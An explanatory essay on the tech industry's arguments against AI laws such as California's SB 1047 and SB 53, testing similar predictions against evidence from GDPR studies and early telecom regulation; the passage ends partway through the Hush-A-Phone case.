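# Tech industry arguments against AI rules and how their predictions have fared

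## The disputed AI rules, the arguments against them, and how to check a prediction

Since 2024 the European Union and several American states have passed the first broad laws on artificial intelligence. Technology companies, venture investors and trade groups have fought most of them, arguing mainly that the rules will slow innovation, cost small firms too much, push companies out, or give foreign rivals the lead. Industry made most of these arguments earlier against rules on privacy, telecoms and online platforms, and those rules are old enough that there is evidence of their effects.

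Much of that evidence comes from three older cases. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is an EU privacy law that has applied since May 2018. Net neutrality is the rule that internet providers must not block, slow or charge extra for particular lawful traffic. Section 230, a 1996 US provision, shields online services from most liability for what their users post, and platforms have resisted many attempts to narrow it.

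Most of the arguments contain a forecast about what a rule will cause. Anyone can check a forecast later if it specifies an outcome, a direction and a time period. The same test applies to forecasts by supporters of AI rules.

### What the laws require

The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, sorts AI systems by risk. It bans a few uses such as social scoring, requires testing and documentation for "high-risk" systems such as software that screens job applicants, and sets separate duties for developers of general-purpose models. In May 2026 the EU's institutions agreed to postpone part of it.

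California's SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024, dealt with catastrophes involving weapons of mass destruction, or cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that kill many people or do at least $500 million of damage. It had a compute threshold, applying only to models whose training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. The July 2024 text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) required developers to write and follow a safety protocol, keep the ability to shut the model down, report safety incidents within 72 hours and, from 2028, hire an outside auditor every year. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024.

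Its successor, SB 53, became law a year later and requires much less. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. They must also publish a report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) summarizes the law as requiring developers to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage the risk. The law sets no standard for how safe a model has to be.

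New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to the law firm Davis Polk, developers of the most advanced models will have to file disclosures, publish detailed risk documents and report safety incidents. A March 2026 amendment brought the act close to SB 53. The amendment adopted SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

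Colorado's law covers decisions about people in areas such as hiring, lending and housing. The 2024 version required companies that build or use high-risk systems to take reasonable care, and it also required annual impact assessments. It never took effect. In May 2026 the state replaced it with a narrower statute that keeps disclosure and record-keeping duties, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. The new version is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, though Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) notes that a pending lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI could delay it.

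### Who opposes them, and where the industry splits

Investors were the loudest opponents of SB 1047. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with stakes in nearly 100 AI developers, campaigned against it, as did Y Combinator, which funds and trains start-ups. Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* lists trade groups that also opposed the bill, including TechNet, the Computer and Communications Industry Association and the Software and Information Industry Association. OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener in August to oppose the bill and express support for federal regulation. In December 2025, an executive order directed federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

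The AI developer Anthropic asked for and got the amendment that stopped California's attorney general from suing over careless safety practices before any harm had occurred or was imminent. A year later, it backed SB 53. The Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed SB 53, while TechNet, the state Chamber of Commerce and the Computer and Communications Industry Association said they would oppose it unless legislators amended it. The Assembly committee cautioned that some of these groups may not have had time to respond to the last changes to the bill.

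Company size also divides the industry. Anjney Midha, then a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, called SB 1047 "regulatory capture", arguing that big companies with lawyers and lobbyists would shape its definitions while start-ups and open-source researchers lost out (Midha (2024), in *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*). People disagreed about whether the bill applied to start-ups at all. An investor with a hundred small holdings, a trade group for large platforms and a laboratory that already runs safety tests stand to lose different things, which is a reason to consider who makes a prediction as well as its content.

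### How often each argument appears

The best count so far comes from seven researchers at Trinity College Dublin and other universities. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, read 100 news articles and looked for what they call capture, meaning ways in which companies bend regulation to their own benefit. They also noted any story that speakers told to justify it. Such a story turned up in 49 of the articles, and the team grouped these stories into 11 recurring framings. The shares for the four framings with published percentages look like this:

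| Framing | All 100 articles | 25 articles the researchers had collected | 75 Reuters articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation stifles innovation | 16% | 24% | 13% |
| Red tape | 15% | 28% | 11% |
| Competitiveness | 12% | 24% | 8% |
| Inconsistent rules | 7% | 12% | 5% |

Appeals to the national interest, such as talk of an AI race, ranked third, between arguments about red tape and competitiveness. The other arguments were rarer: that innovation should come first and regulation later, that regulation limits freedoms, that lawmakers do not understand the technology, that industry can regulate itself, that AI is a collective need, and that AI will cure government inefficiency.

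The right-hand column better shows how common each argument is. The 25 articles came from a private forum where researchers shared stories that already worried them, while the Reuters articles came from a systematic search around three global AI summits between October 2023 and March 2025. Even in the Reuters sample, 13% is only about ten articles.

The coding was also hard to do consistently. Two people read each article, and before comparing notes, they had marked exactly the same capture mechanisms, such as lobbying, in only 21 of the 100. In 35 they had no mechanism in common. They then discussed each disagreement until they agreed on a label or dropped it. The agreement figures don't cover the framings, which came from free-text notes that the team sorted by hand, a process that leaves at least as much room for judgement. The researchers are also open critics of the industry who want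 policymakers to treat corporate capture as an emergency. They classify an argument as a justification for capture whether or not it is true, so a company's claim that a rule will slow its work could be included even if it is correct.

Two important arguments in legislative debates are missing from the 11. One is that existing law already covers the harm. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) made this argument at length in a letter to Wiener, pointing out that federal law already makes it a crime to build bioweapons or carry out large cyberattacks. The other is that bad actors will ignore the rules, so only the law-abiding bear the burden. Both are probably missing because of the source material, since a wire story about a summit has room for a slogan but not for the longer arguments made in letters and hearings.

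*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examines 2,664 substantial public comments on 40 federal dockets about AI (a docket is the public file for a proposed rule or a request for information), using a language model to extract every source the commenters cited. Businesses were the largest group, with 709 comments. At equal length, comments from universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations contained between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many citations as comments from businesses. Only individuals cited less than businesses. Businesses usually cited websites, and their expected number of citations to research articles was 83% lower than to websites.

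Trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of individual businesses, though they speak for many of the same firms. Tran and colleagues suggest that the two divide the work, with firms speaking from experience and associations supplying the law. They acknowledge that they did not examine how commenters used each citation or whether regulators took any notice. Citation counts also don't measure accuracy, and a firm may have better information about its own costs than any published study. Still, a regulator has little to check an unsourced forecast against, which leaves the checking to whoever looks back years later.

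### Hirschman's three types, and their mirror images

The arguments against AI rules fit a classification that the economist Albert Hirschman set out in *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991). He studied two centuries of opposition to the French Revolution, universal suffrage and the welfare state, and found that opponents made three types of argument. They argued that a reform would worsen the problem it addressed (perversity), that it would change nothing (futility), or that it might work but would endanger something valuable that society already had (jeopardy).

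Opponents of SB 1047 used all three types of argument. Midha's charge that a bill aimed at the largest developers would entrench them is a perversity argument. Andreessen Horowitz made a futility argument when it predicted that lawyers would tell companies to list every conceivable risk, leaving the state with safety filings of little value. Its warnings about America's technological lead and California's economy are jeopardy arguments. These types can conflict when one speaker uses more than one of them. A law could do great damage even if its benefits were, in the firm's words, "essentially nil", but not if everyone evaded it.

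Hirschman also described three matching beliefs among reformers: that all good reforms support one another, that only immediate action can prevent disaster, and that history is on their side. Supporters of SB 1047 made arguments of this kind. Sunny Gandhi of the advocacy group Encode Justice wrote in CalMatters' *California shouldn’t buy Big Tech talking point* that bioweapons and attacks on infrastructure were "real possibilities that demand immediate attention". In his public reply to the bill's critics, *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024), Wiener wrote that people always predict that Californian regulation will end innovation and drive companies away, and added, "It never works out that way." He offered a few examples for this sweeping empirical claim about decades of state law.

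Identifying an argument's type does not refute it, since some reforms do backfire. Hirschman advised weighing the risks of both acting and not acting, and remembering that the worst is not always certain to happen. His types are useful here because each is tested with different evidence. A futility claim is wrong if the rule changed behaviour. Checking a perversity claim requires measuring the problem before and after the rule. Checking a jeopardy claim requires measuring something else the rule might harm, such as investment or the number of new firms, and most of the dispute about technology rules is over these claims.

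### Persuading and predicting

An argument can have two quite separate records. It can persuade lawmakers, and it can turn out to be correct.

The tech industry has a strong record of persuading lawmakers on AI. Newsom vetoed SB 1047. According to the Assembly committee's analysis of SB 53, legislators made many changes "to address opposition concerns", including dropping independent audits, raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and lowering the top penalty from $10 million to $1 million. New York cut its penalties, Colorado repealed its first law before it took effect, and the EU postponed part of its own. There were other pressures too. The law firm Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) mentions the Trump administration's efforts to override state AI laws among the concerns that led Colorado to reconsider. Some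 lawmakers also changed their minds. Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both Colorado laws, told reporters that the first "was pretty aggressive" (CBS News, *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*, 2026).

When a rule is stopped, nobody can test the predictions about its effects, and the fact that it was stopped doesn't show whether they were right. Nobody will be able to measure what Colorado's 2024 law would have done to employers, or what SB 1047 would have done to AI research, because neither came into force. The record of accuracy therefore has to come mostly from rules that took effect despite the industry's objections.

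Judging accuracy takes a few steps. The starting point is to restate the claim as a prediction with an outcome, a direction and a period. "This will kill innovation" names none of these properly. "Venture funding for European start-ups will fall within two years of the GDPR" names all of them. (Often the speaker never gave a period, and then a fair reader has to supply a reasonable one and admit to having done so.)

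Then comes the counterfactual: what would have happened without the rule. Investment may fall after a law because interest rates rose. The usual remedy is a comparison group that the rule did not reach, and the usual calculation is difference-in-differences:

effect = (change in the regulated group) − (change in the comparison group)

Suppose funding for regulated firms grows by 4% after a rule, while funding for similar firms elsewhere grows by 10%. The estimated effect of the rule is minus six percentage points, even though funding went up. The method assumes that funding for both groups would have grown at the same rate without the rule, and much of the debate over any particular study is about that assumption.

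Predictions about the new AI laws are hard to check. SB 53 and the RAISE Act put their main duties on a handful of very large developers, and there is no similar group of companies without those duties to compare them with. The other developers are smaller, poorer, or foreign. It may be years before anyone can say much about the effects of these laws, and some effects may never be known.

After the measurement, the prediction gets one of four verdicts:

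- Held up: the outcome moved in the predicted direction by roughly the predicted amount, and the comparison points to the rule as the cause.
- Held in part: the direction was right, but the effect was much smaller or shorter than predicted, or it reached only some of the people named.
- Failed: the evidence was good enough to show the effect, and the effect was not there.
- Untestable: the claim names nothing measurable, no usable comparison exists, or the rule never took effect.

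Sorting predictions into these categories takes some judgement, particularly between the middle two. A prediction of collapse followed by a 2% dip could fit either one, depending largely on whether the speaker used the word "collapse" loosely. Rating a prediction untestable is also different from rating it failed, because it gives no reason to believe the prediction more or less than before.

### A worked case: jail for failing to foresee misuse

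During the fight over SB 1047, opponents said that it could send AI developers to prison. The wording varied, and the variations matter.

Y Combinator gave the strongest version of the warning about jail. Its letter, which roughly 140 start-ups also signed, said that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software" (Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California's AI safety bill*). Andreessen Horowitz was more careful in the introduction to its June 2024 interview with Midha, which said that a developer who misrepresented a model's capabilities to the new state agency could be jailed for perjury. Midha was less careful later in the interview, where he objected to criminal liability "when downstream users do something bad" and doubted that any rational founder would "risk jail time or financial ruin". *California's Proposed AI Safety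 Law Puts Developers at Risk*, a commentary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, raised a milder worry that developers would have to swear to something that even leading researchers did not know how to establish.

The bill's text of 3 July 2024 did contain a perjury clause. A developer had to certify "under penalty of perjury" that it complied with the bill's safety requirements, both every year and within 30 days of releasing a model. The annual certificate, signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior, had to describe the critical harms the model "may reasonably cause or enable" and assess the risk that the safety protocol would fall short.

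A perjury conviction in California, however, requires that the defendant wilfully stated that something was true while knowing it was false, as Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) explains. An officer who signs an honest assessment does not commit perjury if a user later finds a way to misuse the model that nobody at the company had thought of. Y Combinator's sentence therefore applied the criminal clause to the wrong conduct. The company might still face a civil suit, which carries no prison term but can bring a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training for a first violation and 30% for later ones.

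A claim about what a legal text would change can be checked against the law as it stood before. Californians already face perjury charges for deliberate lies on tax returns and driving licence applications, as Wiener pointed out in his July letter. SB 1047 would have made it a crime to lie deliberately in one more document.

Andreessen Horowitz replied on 2 August with the best version of the critics' case. The firm accepted that Wiener was "generally correct that perjury requires purposeful conduct", but objected that the certificate required inherently vague judgements. Officers would have to decide which risks to include and how to describe them, and could face criminal liability if they "fail to include some dire consequence, regardless of likelihood". The firm defined wilfulness as a willingness to commit the act and knowledge of the facts in question.

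That definition covers wilful conduct in general, but perjury also requires knowing that the statement was false. An officer who leaves out a risk because it seems far-fetched does not know the certificate to be false. It is hard to see why an officer who believes a risk is real and hides it should be safe from prosecution. The firm's argument about incentives is stronger, because a cautious lawyer would advise any signatory to list everything. Critics also worried about an ambitious prosecutor. Brookings accepted that concern but noted that prosecutors rarely bring perjury charges and rarely win them. No court ever interpreted the clause, so this reading rests on its text and the ordinary elements of perjury.

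The verdicts therefore depend on how each claim was worded. Y Combinator's claim was wrong. The more careful sentence in Andreessen Horowitz's introduction was right, provided "misrepresenting" means doing so knowingly. Midha's looser remarks were wrong for the same reason as Y Combinator's claim. The August letter's prediction that fear of prosecution would have "a chilling effect" on developers cannot be tested, because the clause never applied to anyone.

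The claim was very persuasive. The Legislature amended the bill twice more that August (LegiScan, *Bill Texts*, 2024), and the final version replaced the perjury clause with ordinary civil liability for lying in documents filed with the government. Brookings doubted that the change would make much practical difference. SB 53 went further the next year. It bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk but exempts those that a developer made in good faith and with reasonable grounds, which addresses most of what Andreessen Horowitz had asked about.

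Checking a bill's text sometimes supports its critics. The AI researcher Fei-Fei Li argued that SB 1047's shutdown requirement would kill open-source AI, since developers cannot switch off a model that anyone can download. Wiener replied that the requirement covered only models within the developer's control. But the July definition of a full shutdown applied that limit only to derivative models, not to "a covered model". Brookings called the point ambiguous, and the Legislature extended the limit to covered models in August. Li's claim was therefore partly right about the July text.

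Someone who knows the relevant law can settle disputes like these by reading the bill, perhaps in an afternoon. Any legislator could have settled the jail claim in the week Y Combinator made it. But claims about how a rule will affect investment, prices or the number of new firms can't be tested until the rule has been in force for some time and somebody has found a fair comparison. For the GDPR, that took several years.

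## The claim that rules reduce innovation, tested on European privacy law

The claim that regulation stifles innovation was the most common of the stories that Birhane and colleagues counted in news coverage. Spelled out, it has three steps:

1. A rule makes new products more expensive or riskier to launch.
2. Developers and investors respond by launching and funding fewer of them.
3. The loss is greater than the harm the rule prevents.

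Evidence can settle whether rules raise costs and lead people to cut back, but whether the loss is too great is a value judgement. Someone who cares a lot about privacy may accept a 20% drop in start-up funding, while someone who doesn't may object to a 2% drop, even if both have the facts right.

Economists have tested this claim most thoroughly on the GDPR. The law requires a legal basis, such as consent, for any use of personal data. It gives people the right to see and delete the data an organisation holds on them, and it allows fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. The EU adopted it in April 2016, and it became enforceable two years later. Foreign firms must also comply if they serve people in the EU.

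Few people dispute that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) raised costs. Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) surveyed 650 German app developers for *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*. When asked about the challenges of complying, 85% mentioned administrative burdens and 48% mentioned additional costs. Johnson's review of the early studies, *Economic Research on Privacy Regulation* (2022), cites a 2018 survey of German firms in general, in which 35.0% said that data protection rules hampered their innovation and 4.7% said that the rules helped it. It is harder to establish whether developers then built less and investors invested less.

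### Venture investment

The best-known evidence concerns venture capital. *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2021) compares start-ups in the EU with start-ups in the United States before and after the law, using two commercial databases of funding rounds from January 2014 to April 2019. The EU had 26.1% fewer deals a month than if it had followed the American trend, according to *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021), a summary by the journal's publisher, INFORMS. The gap was about 31% for start-ups that relied heavily on data and 34% for early-stage deals. A comparison with the rest of the world gave similar results. Most of the effect appeared after May 2018, when the law became enforceable, and it was largest in the first six months.

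The figure was much larger when first publicised. In November 2018, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, cited an early draft of the same research in *Venture capital invested in EU technology firms has fallen*, reporting falls of more than 50% in the money invested and 18% in the number of deals. The draft had only a few months of data from after the law took effect, and its figures were gaps between Europe and America, which ITIF presented as outright falls. ITIF said the study had validated the prediction that the GDPR would hamper European firms' ability to compete globally, which a few months of funding data cannot show.

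Jin, Jia and Wagman returned to the subject with the economist Mario Leccese in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (2025), which studied about 98,000 deals from 2014 to 2019 and separated them by where the lead investor was based. They counted deals each month in 24 European countries and every American state, and controlled for local conditions such as unemployment and interest rates. After May 2018, the number of European deals led by American investors fell by 20.6% relative to the comparison group, and the money in them fell by 13.2%. The number of deals led by European investors fell by 13.0% and the money in them by 4.5%, but neither fall was significant at the usual 5% level.

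American investors partly adapted by more often joining rounds led by a European investor, who presumably knew the law better. The number of European deals with American investors was down by as much as 26% in the first ten months, but the gap had narrowed to about 15% by the end of 2019.

Two of the four economists, Jia and Wagman, disclose support from Data Catalyst, which is a reason to want an independent replication. Other researchers can buy the databases the study used. When ITIF (2025) cited the new study, the headline figure was a 13% reduction in investment by Americans. The 2018 headline figure covered investment from all sources, so the two don't measure the same thing, but the later one is much smaller.

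There are two reasons to doubt the exact size of these estimates. The first, which Johnson notes, is that capital flows freely between regions and may carry the law's effects into the comparison group. Suppose Europe starts with 100 deals a month and America with 200, roughly the ratio in the 2025 data. If ten European deals move to America, Europe is down 10% and America is up 5%, so the estimated fall would be about 14%. At most, if every lost deal had moved to America, this bias would mean that the 26.1% estimate from 2021 reflects a real European loss of about 19%, which is still large.

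The other problem, as Johnson warns, is that any large economic shock confined to the EU after May 2018 would distort many of the GDPR studies at once. The Brexit negotiations are an obvious candidate, since Jia and colleagues count Britain among the regulated countries. However, Brexit doesn't explain why start-ups that relied on data suffered more. In the 2025 estimates, American-led deals fell by about 25% for data-related start-ups and about 15% for the others. Johnson also reports larger effects in countries whose regulators had a reputation for strictness, even after allowing for national income. Attributing the whole 15% fall to other causes would leave the GDPR responsible for only the ten-point difference, which probably understates its effect because the law covers ordinary start-ups too.

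As predicted, venture funding for European start-ups fell below the level the comparison implied within two years of the GDPR. Claims that the law halved investment were partly right, because the effect was real but much smaller, and it was shrinking. These studies can't show whether it later vanished, since their data stop just before the pandemic.

### The apps that disappeared from Google Play

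Janßen and colleagues tracked 4.1 million apps on Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. About 100,000 apps had been leaving the store each quarter, but 600,000 left in the quarter when the GDPR took effect. The number of apps on offer fell by about a third, from 2.8 million at the end of 2017 to a little under 2 million at the end of 2018. Launches of new apps fell by 47.2%.

Janßen and colleagues looked for a comparison group and didn't find one. Of the apps made by EU developers, 42.1% left within a year of the GDPR. For developers in Israel, India, Japan, Korea, Russia and Taiwan, the figures ranged from 37.7% to 50%. The economists interpret this as a sign that the GDPR affected the whole world. A global cause unrelated to the GDPR, such as a change of policy at Google, would produce the same numbers.

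In a 2022 University of Oxford response, computer scientists Konrad Kollnig and Reuben Binns point out that the decline in apps on Google's store began eight weeks before the GDPR took effect, when about 117,000 apps disappeared in a single day in late March 2018. The number of apps on Apple's App Store hardly changed between the first and second quarters of that year. Kollnig and Binns suggest that Google was removing old, copied and non-compliant apps that it had let accumulate for a decade, while Apple had always removed such apps as it went along.

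Part of this explanation is weak. Kollnig and Binns rely heavily on a rule, announced in December 2017, that apps must be built for recent versions of Android. That rule covered only new apps and updates, and Google did not apply it until the second half of 2018, so it can't explain why old apps disappeared in March and April. A sweep for copied apps, or for apps that collected personal data without a privacy policy, fits the timing better. In early 2017, Google had threatened to remove apps that collected such data without a policy. Janßen and colleagues rule this out because Google's deadline passed a year before the GDPR. Kollnig and Binns reply that the number of apps didn't dip in 2017, which suggests that Google acted on the threat later.

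Among apps that requested sensitive permissions, such as access to a phone's location or contacts, 29.7% left within one quarter, against 15.6% of other apps. Developers' fear of the GDPR could explain the difference, but so could Google removing apps that misused personal data. Google knows how many apps it removed and how many their developers withdrew, but it hasn't published the figures. Until it does, the claim that the GDPR caused a third of apps to exit can't be tested. The law did cause some exits, since one in seven of the surveyed German developers said they had withdrawn an app because of it.

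The fall in new apps is harder to blame on Google, because launches halved on Apple's store too. The fall began in 2017, before the law applied, possibly because developers saw the law coming or because the app boom was ending. The study had no unregulated region for comparison, so it can't separate these explanations. In the survey, one developer in eleven had decided against launching a finished app. That suggests a smaller effect than a halving, though the survey missed developers who had given up altogether and apps that nobody started.

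How much users lost also depends on whether they would have used the missing apps. Those that left around the time of the GDPR accounted for only about 3.3% of usage, so their removal had little effect on users. The apps that never launched would have included some popular ones, because developers are bad at guessing which apps will succeed. If nobody can tell in advance, a rule that stops half of all launches also stops about half of the future hits. Janßen and colleagues found that the number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40.0%, not much less than the fall in launches.

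From this they estimated that the GDPR would eventually reduce the benefit people get from apps by 32%, once the smaller generations had replaced the older ones. That estimate assumes that developers cannot predict an app's success at all. When the economists allowed developers a little foresight, enough to match the 40.0% figure, the estimated loss fell to 17.5%. Both numbers assume that the GDPR caused the whole fall in launches, so they are best read as upper estimates.

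### Data storage and computing

The GDPR also reduced the amount of data that firms keep. Mert Demirer and three other economists used confidential records from a large cloud computing provider for 2015 to 2021 to compare European firms with similar American ones. European firms cut their data storage by 26% and their data processing by 15%, according to *A Report Card on the Impact of Europe's Privacy Regulation* (Yun, 2024), a review of 31 studies. The economists also found that firms could not easily make up for having less data by doing more computing.

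A firm that deletes old customer records has less to analyse but also less for a thief to steal, so whether the fall in storage counts as damage depends on what one wants from the law. The fall is partly an intended effect, since the GDPR requires organisations to collect no more data than they need. The study shows that the rule changed behaviour, which refutes the argument that it would be futile because companies would carry on as before, but the study doesn't show how many products they gave up.

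### What the reviews conclude

Johnson, a Boston University economist who worked on some of the studies, concluded in 2022 that they had "largely—though not universally" found harm to firms. Profits, investment and the number of new apps had fallen, and firms that were small or relied on data were harmed more. He called the evidence on innovation "somewhat mixed". His main criticism was that economists had documented the law's unintended effects and perhaps neglected its intended ones.

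Yun, a law professor at George Mason University, reviewed a larger set of studies two years later and was more critical of the GDPR. He accepted that tracking had declined and that some people had used their right to opt out, but he thought these gains came at a substantial cost, particularly for small firms. He called the law "a cautionary tale" for other governments, though he also wrote that the overall balance can't be known precisely.

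The two men mostly read the same research but differ in how much weight they give to lost innovation. Later evidence goes against Yun's claim that there was "no reason to believe" the fall in start-up deals would ease over the years. The 2021 study had already found a weaker effect after six months, and the 2025 study found that the American pullback had shrunk by more than a third before the end of 2019.

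Many of the 31 studies compare Europe with America around the same date in May 2018, so they are not independent tests, and a flaw in that comparison would affect them all. Yun notes that several are working papers that have not been peer reviewed. Some studies found no harm. News sites in the EU kept publishing as much as American ones, and the GDPR had no visible effect on the agreements through which networks exchange internet traffic.

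### Lost, delayed or redirected

Some effects faded quickly. In May 2018, websites cut back on outside companies that track visitors, but within a few months the number of trackers was back to its earlier level. Johnson suggests that the reasons include weak enforcement and low compliance, so the rebound may not show that the law itself does little lasting harm. Regulators did not fine this industry until the end of 2020. If firms recovered partly because they ignored the rule, strict enforcement could do more harm than the studies found.

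Even so, the law may have slowed the growth of tracking. One research team followed websites that the GDPR covered and websites that it didn't. Both groups started with an average of 12 trackers per site. Later the exempt sites averaged 21 and the regulated sites averaged 19.

In other cases firms seem to have changed what they worked on. Interviews with start-ups and lawyers in 2018 found entrepreneurs who had abandoned products and others who were building encryption and compliance software. A study of firms' patents estimated that IT service companies patented 30% more, though the estimate was imprecise. The German survey found that innovation became more incremental, with fewer radically new products.

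This evidence weakens the claim that the GDPR reduced innovation across the board, but it gives little support to the law's defenders. Compliance software is useful mainly to people who have to comply. The shift from radical to incremental work is also a drawback, one that wouldn't show up in a simple count of new products. Surveys and patents are crude measures of innovation, and the German figures are self-reported by firms.

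### Weighing the loss against the privacy gained

Janßen and colleagues are among the few who tried to estimate both the harm and the benefit to consumers in dollars. They estimated that each person would lose $28.74 a year from having fewer apps. The average app requested 1.42 sensitive permissions before the GDPR and 1.32 afterwards, and earlier research had valued each permission avoided at between $0.25 and $2.50 a year. Across the 45 apps on a typical phone, the privacy gain came to between $1.13 and $11.25 per person a year, much less than the loss.

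The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If developers have modest foresight, as the economists assumed in their alternative estimate, the loss falls to about $16 a year, not far above the top of the range for the gain. The economists had little confidence in the dollar value of the loss. They also counted only app permissions, and the GDPR does much more than limit those. Before the law took effect, another team asked Polish students what they would pay for four of its data rights, and the answers added up to €6.50 a month, or €78 a year. That is much more than the estimated loss from apps, but the question was hypothetical, and a full account would also have to include losses outside the app market.

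These figures are too far apart for measurement alone to support the judgement that the loss outweighs the benefit. Janßen and colleagues said they were hesitant to conclude from their results whether the GDPR was a good idea.

Supporters of the GDPR also made predictions, and their record is mixed. They hoped it would give people more control and more confidence online. A German study that combined a panel survey with an experiment found no increase in trust in the organisations that collect data. Annual surveys of Norwegian university students from 2018 to 2020 found no rise in their sense of control over their data. Supporters also predicted that less data would be collected, which was partly right. Firms stored less, but the share of new apps that asked for sensitive permissions fell by only about six percentage points, or about two after adjusting for the existing trend.

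Some benefits of a privacy law are hard to observe. The GDPR requires organisations to report data breaches, for instance, so reported breaches may rise even if actual breaches fall. Researchers can look up investors' deals in a database, but they have no record of thefts that the law prevented. The published evidence will therefore tend to make a privacy law look worse than it is, though nobody knows by how much.

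### Europe's lag has older causes

People often cite the GDPR to explain why Europe has so few large technology companies. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, rejects this explanation in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024). She argues that Europe could relax its digital rules and still lag behind, because the gap comes mainly from a market still divided by national laws and languages, shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy rules, a culture that punishes failure, and immigration policies that do little to attract skilled foreigners.

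Figures that Jia and colleagues cite support her point about the size of the gap. Over the past decade, venture investment averaged 0.2% of GDP a year in the EU and 0.7% in the United States. Since 2013, the United States has had 137 venture funds larger than $1 billion, and the EU has had 11. If the GDPR had reduced European investment by a quarter and repealing it restored all of that, Europe would still reach less than 0.3% of GDP, and most of the gap would remain.

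Bradford and the investment studies can both be right, though, because she explains why Europe started so far behind and they estimate how much one law changed its position. A shortage of local capital may even make the law's effect worse, because European start-ups then depend more on the American investors who pulled back. Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, blamed both the weak venture market and the burden of regulation in his 2024 report on European competitiveness. The GDPR studies are far from proof that regulation made Europe fall behind.

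### What carries over to AI

The GDPR applies to almost every organisation that handles personal data, from a hospital to a two-person app company, while SB 53 and the RAISE Act mainly bind the largest AI developers. In the GDPR studies, the damage was greatest among new start-ups, because investors couldn't tell what compliance would require or cost. Investors in a start-up that a frontier AI law doesn't cover face much less of this uncertainty. Using the GDPR figures to predict how SB 53 will affect start-up funding is therefore a mistake.

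A weaker version of the argument does apply to AI. Jia and colleagues point out that many young companies in 2018 relied on the large platforms for their compliance and had to wait to learn what Google, Apple and Facebook would require of them. Many AI start-ups build on models from a few large developers, so they would be affected if a frontier law made those developers delay a model or restrict access to it. Few of these start-ups would have duties under the law, so a study of the frontier laws would have to look for this effect in the models' release dates and terms.

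The EU AI Act is a closer match. Its duties for high-risk systems can apply to a small firm that sells software for screening job applicants, and the firm's investors face much the same uncertainty as investors did in 2018. There is also some direct evidence about AI companies under the GDPR. In one survey, AI start-ups said the GDPR had led them to create new positions, move resources and delete data. Yun describes a study of takeovers of AI companies in which returns fell on average after the GDPR, but rose by 15% to 24% when the buyer wanted the technology for customer service or cybersecurity.

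A better way to measure the AI Act's effects than comparing European with American AI funding would be to compare European start-ups that build high-risk AI systems with European AI start-ups that don't. Investment in American AI companies has surged since 2023 for reasons unrelated to European law, and a comparison with America would wrongly count the resulting gap as an effect of the act. Within Europe, the industry's claim could be tested as a prediction that the high-risk group will raise less money than the other group within two years of the duties taking effect.

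Venture investment changed little after the EU adopted the GDPR in 2016 but fell when the law became enforceable two years later. The EU has postponed part of the AI Act, so steady funding today would not show that the postponed duties are harmless. If they do reduce funding, the first estimates will probably cover the first few months after they apply, the period when the GDPR's effect looked largest.

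## The claim that rules reduce investment, tested on telecom

The GDPR studies followed money into start-ups. A related claim concerns infrastructure: that a rule will lead a few very large companies to spend less on cables, masts or data centres. AI developers resemble telephone companies in this respect, because both depend on expensive equipment that takes years to earn back its cost. The argument runs like this:

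1. A company builds only if it expects future revenue to cover the cost.
2. A rule removes a source of revenue, or makes price controls more likely later.
3. The company expects to earn less, so it builds less.
4. Customers end up with worse service than they would have had without the rule.

### AT&T and other people's devices

For much of the twentieth century AT&T ran most of the American telephone network and owned the phones attached to it. Its tariff, the terms it filed with the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), banned any device "not furnished by the telephone company". AT&T defended the ban by predicting that outside devices would harm the network and slow its improvement, a broader claim than the one about investment.

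The Hush-A-Phone was a cup that snapped onto a telephone so that people nearby could not overhear the caller. About 41,000 were in use in 1950, roughly one for every 850 AT&T telephones. *The Myth of Hush-A-Phone v. United States* (Jasper Tran, 2019) shows that the manufacturer brought the case, although popular accounts say that AT&T sued. AT&T had been telling sellers and users that the cup broke the company's rules, and some distributors had stopped selling it.

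The FCC took seven years to decide the complaint, and in December 1955 it ruled for AT&T, even though it had found that the cup did no physical harm to the network. AT&T's only claim of a physical effect was that the clumsy cup would leave more phones off the hook, which the FCC called "largely conjectural". The FCC ruled against the cup because the person at the other end heard a quieter, slightly distorted voice.

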